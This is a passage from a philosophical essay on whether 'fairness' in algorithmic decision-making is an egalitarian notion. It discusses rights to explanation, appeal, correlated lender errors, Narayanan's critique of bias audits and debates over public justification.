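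Not every interest justifies a right, because rights restrict what other people may do. Following Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that a right is justified only if it protects a weighty interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks self-advocacy is a weighty enough interest when people deal with hierarchical institutions they cannot realistically avoid, where officials have power over the people below them and knowledge of the rules is scattered across the organisation. She concludes that such institutions owe people an explanation of how the rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules. The argument also applies to a bureaucracy with no computers. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns from the court what he is accused of.

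Vredenburgh gives two reasons why opacity makes institutions unfair or illegitimate, and only one of them is a problem for egalitarians. The first is that punishment is legitimate only if people could have avoided it by following the rules. A secret law fails this condition even if the state hides it from everyone. The second is that people compete fairly for a job only if they can all find out equally well what the employer wants. As she says, this is a point about equality of opportunity. An employer could meet this condition by telling none of the applicants what it wants.

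Explanation may also matter because of what it shows about the decision-maker. Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025), argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Some concern what decision-makers know and believe about a person, and others concern how they act on it. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, which counts heavily against opaque systems. This account may cover cases that Vredenburgh's does not. A dismissed teacher who has already found a better job may not want to appeal or learn the rules. But if officials dismissed her because of a number they could not interpret, they may still have failed to consider her properly.

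Some philosophers doubt that there is a general right to explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by the research group MINT (2025). Vredenburgh can partly avoid the feasibility problem because she asks for the rules behind a decision, not for every calculation. If even the rules can't be found, she could conclude that a court or a school should not use the system. That conclusion is harder to accept in medicine, where an opaque system might save more lives than one that doctors can explain.

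### Someone who can be answered

People also object when no human makes the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Eggert's view that machines lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. Danielle Citron worries that automation can deprive people of a chance to challenge a decision and be heard.

A human in the process does not guarantee either. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) retells the experience of Viana Ferguson, a former content moderator for Facebook. She saw a photograph of a white family with a black child, with a caption saying that a home needs a pet. The racism was plain to her, but she could not persuade her manager to remove the post, because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and the caption together. Ferguson had moral receptiveness but no power to act on it, so a user who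 complained to her would have been no better off than one who complained to a machine.

People can be severely harmed when they have no way to appeal an automated decision. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan treats such cases as failures of procedure, since authorities often rely on flawed data and give the accused no way to contest it. He adds that companies resist offering appeals because appeals need staff, and they automated largely to employ fewer people.

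Letting humans override an algorithm can also create inequalities. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, Albright found that judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations were more likely to demand cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation if the defendant was black. So a court that restores human discretion to address one complaint of unfairness may give defendants grounds for another.

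### Jamila and the ten lenders

Creel and Hellman's concern about arbitrary rules that shut people out of every loan lies on the border between the two types of complaint. Suppose every borrower named Jamila in a lender's records happened to default. The lender's model might then mark down a new applicant because she has that name, although it has nothing to do with repaying loans. (If the name stood in for race, this would be discrimination by proxy.) Every other lender might reject her too, even using a different product, if the developers trained all the products on the same data.

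Imagine ten lenders and 1,000 people who would repay a loan. Each lender wrongly rejects 100 of them.

| | Lenders make different mistakes | Lenders make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| People each lender wrongly rejects | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People whom one lender rejects | 1,000 | 0 |
| People whom all ten reject | 0 | 100 |

Anyone who checks one lender at a time will find the same error rates in both cases. But in the first case everybody can borrow from nine lenders, and in the second 100 people cannot borrow at all.

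Those 100 people are worse off than the other 900, so an egalitarian can object. But the 100 people's complaint does not seem to depend on how the 900 fare. If all ten lenders adopted an absurd rule that shut out everybody, the inequality would disappear, but the 100 would still have no access to credit.

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) nevertheless treat such exclusion as a problem of equal opportunity. They use Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a decision point that people must pass to reach later opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing it rules a person out completely. They argue that severe bottlenecks often violate equal opportunity even when the test is well justified. For example, even if the state in Williams's warrior society trained every child identically from birth, a child with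 a gift for writing could still object that fighting was the only way to succeed.

That child's opportunities are equal to everyone else's, but the complaint is that there are too few. Jain and colleagues are in effect asking for enough different paths, which is closer to sufficiency than to equality. The placeholder view can include this concern if sufficiency counts as egalitarian.

### Widen, rename or concede

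Defenders of the placeholder view could widen it to cover non-comparative complaints. Vredenburgh's argument helps them somewhat, because it starts from the power that institutions hold over people, and relational egalitarians object to unaccountable power. The random draw is harder to include, because it wastes the abilities of qualified applicants without obviously dominating or demeaning anyone. To cover every such case, defenders would have to say that "fairness" stands for any moral complaint about a decision, and their view would no longer be about equality.

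Another answer is to call these complaints matters of justice and keep "fairness" for comparisons. American constitutional law has a similar division. Courts mostly use the equal protection clause to ask whether the state treats a person as well as others, and the due process clause to ask whether it treats her as it should. Binns makes a similar division in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017), where he discusses a bank's duty to justify refusing a loan as a matter of accountability, and treats fairness as one of the standards the bank might cite.

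Renaming the complaints makes the placeholder view less accurate as a description of how people talk. An article in Tech Policy Press on the European Union's data protection and AI laws uses "procedural fairness" to cover transparency, human oversight and the right to an explanation. Anyone who insists that such writers are really discussing justice corrects their usage instead of describing it. A defender of the view could also reclassify any counterexample in the same way, so no counterexample could refute it.

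The remaining option is to concede that the list of concerns is incomplete and that some of the missing ones are not egalitarian. Binns could then no longer call everything that "fairness" stands for egalitarian. His advice to say which principle one means would still apply, with more principles to choose from. This is probably the best answer, because it fits how people use the word "fairness" and does not require anyone to show that a complaint about a secret charge is a complaint about inequality.

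### Fairness as a category error

A category error is ascribing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a colour to a number. Narayanan thinks people may be making this mistake when they ask whether an algorithm is fair. If they are asking about the algorithm's statistical properties, the answer has little bearing on justice. If they are asking about the whole decision-making process, they cannot find the answer by studying the algorithm alone.

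After Kentucky courts began using a risk assessment tool, white defendants benefited more than black ones. Megan Stevenson traced this to differences between counties. Judges in mostly white rural areas relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities did, while release rates within the same county rose by similar amounts for black and white defendants. An audit of the tool's error rates would not have predicted this result, because it depended on how judges in different places responded to the tool.

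Narayanan also argues that looking for discrimination distracts from most of the harm. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants would still struggle to understand or contest their scores. He takes no side on whether such detention is wrong, but argues that the question deserves as much attention as the disparity.

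One study he cites suggests how serious the neglected question is. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short periods in jail are so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. A survey about imagined choices is an uncertain guide to the value of liberty. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, a court that used COMPAS to detain people would wrong most of them, and equalising the error rates would distribute these wrongs evenly without preventing them.

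Narayanan's other main example is hiring. Companies that sell software for screening applicants routinely have it audited for bias and advertise the results. As far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Some products score applicants on a recorded video interview, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, which analyses videos, and found that it scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

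This evidence covers one product, and without independent audits the validity of the others is unknown. But a worthless method can pass a bias audit, as the random draw showed. Narayanan thinks such tools do harm even without a disparity, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will earn a good score. He adds that employers use them mainly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers and psychologists who design the tools. No standard fairness measure can detect that pattern, because each is applied to one system at a time.

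That last objection is egalitarian, and so is much of his complaint about demeaning treatment. His argument is therefore less an objection to caring about equality than to looking for inequality only inside an algorithm. The objections about detention and validity are different, because they would still apply if every group fared the same.

### Studying the whole organisation

Narayanan proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning organisations that use algorithms to make decisions, together with the people they affect. This research would include choices that fairness research usually takes as fixed. A welfare agency might do more good by spending its money on helping more people than on a model that ranks them more precisely. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that this can happen under certain conditions. A college that predicts which students will drop out might give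 the same score to one who is struggling with the work and one who is leaving to run a well-funded company, though only the struggling student needs its help.

He also draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, which is relevant to Binns's advice to name a principle before choosing a measure. Lindblom argued that officials cannot say in the abstract how much they value, for instance, speed against accuracy. They find out by choosing between particular policies that offer different amounts of each. If Lindblom is right, an official who names a principle in advance may be guessing, and whoever builds the model will turn that guess into a formula. Narayanan suggests weighing values while building and testing the model, so that people can see what each choice would do. People could do this and still follow Binns's advice if they treated their first statement of a principle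 as a draft.

Fairness measures may still have a use within this larger study. In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat them as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, but say developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. Similarly, a high temperature is a sign of illness, but cooling the patient doesn't cure it. Narayanan still accepts that equal error rates are a meaningful measure, and he credits public scrutiny with some improvements. For example, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV screener, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concern that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

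These successes suggest that the term "category error" is too strong. If only organisations can be fair or unfair, "this algorithm is unfair" can be shorthand for "an organisation treats people unfairly by using this algorithm". The shorthand becomes a mistake when someone assumes that correcting the algorithm's numbers is enough to make the organisation's treatment of people fair.

### Who may call an algorithm biased?

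A recent argument accepts that egalitarian standards can apply to algorithms but denies that their supporters may impose them on others. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, reason as follows:

1. Calling an algorithm biased, in a regulation, an official guideline or a campaign, amounts to demanding that someone improve it, restrict its use or compensate its victims.
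2. People may make moral demands in such settings only if nobody could reasonably disagree with them. Otherwise they are pushing others around and failing to treat them as moral equals.
3. The usual accounts of bias assume that justice requires some form of equality, and that any action that contributes to an unjust situation is itself wrong.
4. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.

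They conclude that it is wrong to use those accounts in such settings. The argument does not apply to seminar discussions, or to a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release. They count a disagreement as reasonable only if both sides have equally good evidence and adequate moral motivation, and the disagreement would persist even if both sides reasoned flawlessly.

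Muralidharan and colleagues' main example is an eye disease that can develop in people with diabetes. Trained staff detect 90% of serious cases. An algorithm would detect 97% in one ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. Egalitarians see something wrong with the new gap, but every group does better than before, and someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum may see nothing wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore say that critics should not call this algorithm biased. If it detected only 89% of serious cases in M, doctors who relied on it would give those patients less than the normal standard of care. Critics could then call it biased, because egalitarians, utilitarians and libertarians would all have reasons to object.

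The example becomes harder when M is already disadvantaged. Suppose members of M are at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of those whom staff refer to a specialist, because insecure work makes it difficult to attend screening. The algorithm would refer more members of M than staff do, but their share of referrals would fall to 7.1% because referrals of other patients would rise by a slightly larger proportion. Muralidharan and colleagues think people can reasonably deny that a doctor does wrong by using the algorithm, because doctors may not be responsible for correcting workplace injustice. They compare using it to Taylor Swift selling tickets, which may widen unjust inequalities without being wrong.

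On their own account, an algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are neglecting their responsibilities. Oddly, the first condition means that an algorithm that detected 89% of cases in every group would not be biased, even though it would fall short of the standard of care for all of them. All sides condemn the version that fails M mainly because it falls below a minimum, which is a non-comparative complaint.

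### The bank has power too

The best reply starts from the fact that a bank that refuses loans by algorithm exercises power over borrowers, who may reasonably reject its standards. In his 2017 article, Binns argues that organisations should be able to justify their algorithms by principles that all reasonable people could accept, and he suggests that these might include equality of opportunity and a just distribution of income. His account requires the bank to justify itself to the borrower, whereas Muralidharan and colleagues put the burden on the borrower's supporters to justify themselves to the bank.

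Muralidharan and colleagues object to unjustified demands because of the power behind them, and a bank usually has more power than a protester. This weakens a reply they could make, that a bank makes no moral demand when it refuses a loan. They let the least demanding reasonable view prevail in public disputes, which in practice favours whoever is already making the decisions. In *Policing the borders of bioethics*, Søren Holm (2025) observes that the scope and use of Rawls's idea of public reason have arguably changed since bioethicists adopted it. Binns notes that philosophers have mainly applied the idea to state coercion. His extension of it to companies is also controversial, but it at least covers both sides of the dispute.

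Their argument also depends on equality. They say that imposing a contestable demand is wrong because it fails to treat people as moral equals, so they cannot also hold that people's equal moral standing is open to reasonable disagreement. Their argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the view that justice requires equal shares than to Hellman's or Moreau's accounts of discrimination, which start from equal standing.

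It is also unclear which views are reasonable. Muralidharan and colleagues exclude libertarians who see nothing wrong with rejecting a black borrower and accepting a white one with the same risk, because those libertarians would struggle to explain away the disrespect or harm. An egalitarian could try to exclude more permissive views with similar arguments. Deciding which views are reasonable therefore requires having much of the debate about justice that the requirement was supposed to avoid. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that each view has to be shown to be reasonable.

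In *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, Benton criticises Binns's reliance on public reason and calls for an audit of the moral assumptions of the societies that build and use algorithms. If nearly everyone shares a prejudice, a widely accepted justification may contain it.

### Leaving the question to politics

Narayanan shares the suspicion that scholars are trying to settle political questions without politics. In 2016 Amazon used data on costs and efficiency to choose where to offer free same-day delivery. Journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to have access to it. Narayanan considers the policy unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities. But he thinks scholars cannot settle how much disparity is acceptable, or how much Amazon must do to put right the country's past. People can devise a fairness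 measure to support almost any answer, and he thinks the choice belongs to democratic politics, including public debate outside elections.

Narayanan and Muralidharan and colleagues disagree about what would make a demanding standard legitimate. If campaigners persuaded most Americans that Amazon should serve black and white neighbourhoods equally, Narayanan could welcome a law requiring it. Muralidharan and colleagues would not consider a majority enough, because a minority might still reasonably disagree. They also restrict what campaigners may demand in the meantime, whereas Narayanan thinks fairness researchers have done too little to change public opinion.

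His view is the more plausible account of how a society should adopt rules for companies, since no law on such matters will satisfy every reasonable person. It is less plausible as an account of what fairness requires. He argues partly that the public will resist standards it dislikes, but that affects what reformers can achieve rather than what is fair. Voters may also care little about a disparity that harms a small group, and one purpose of anti-discrimination law is to protect such groups from majorities. Black residents outside the delivery area could be outvoted and still be right that Amazon treats them unfairly.
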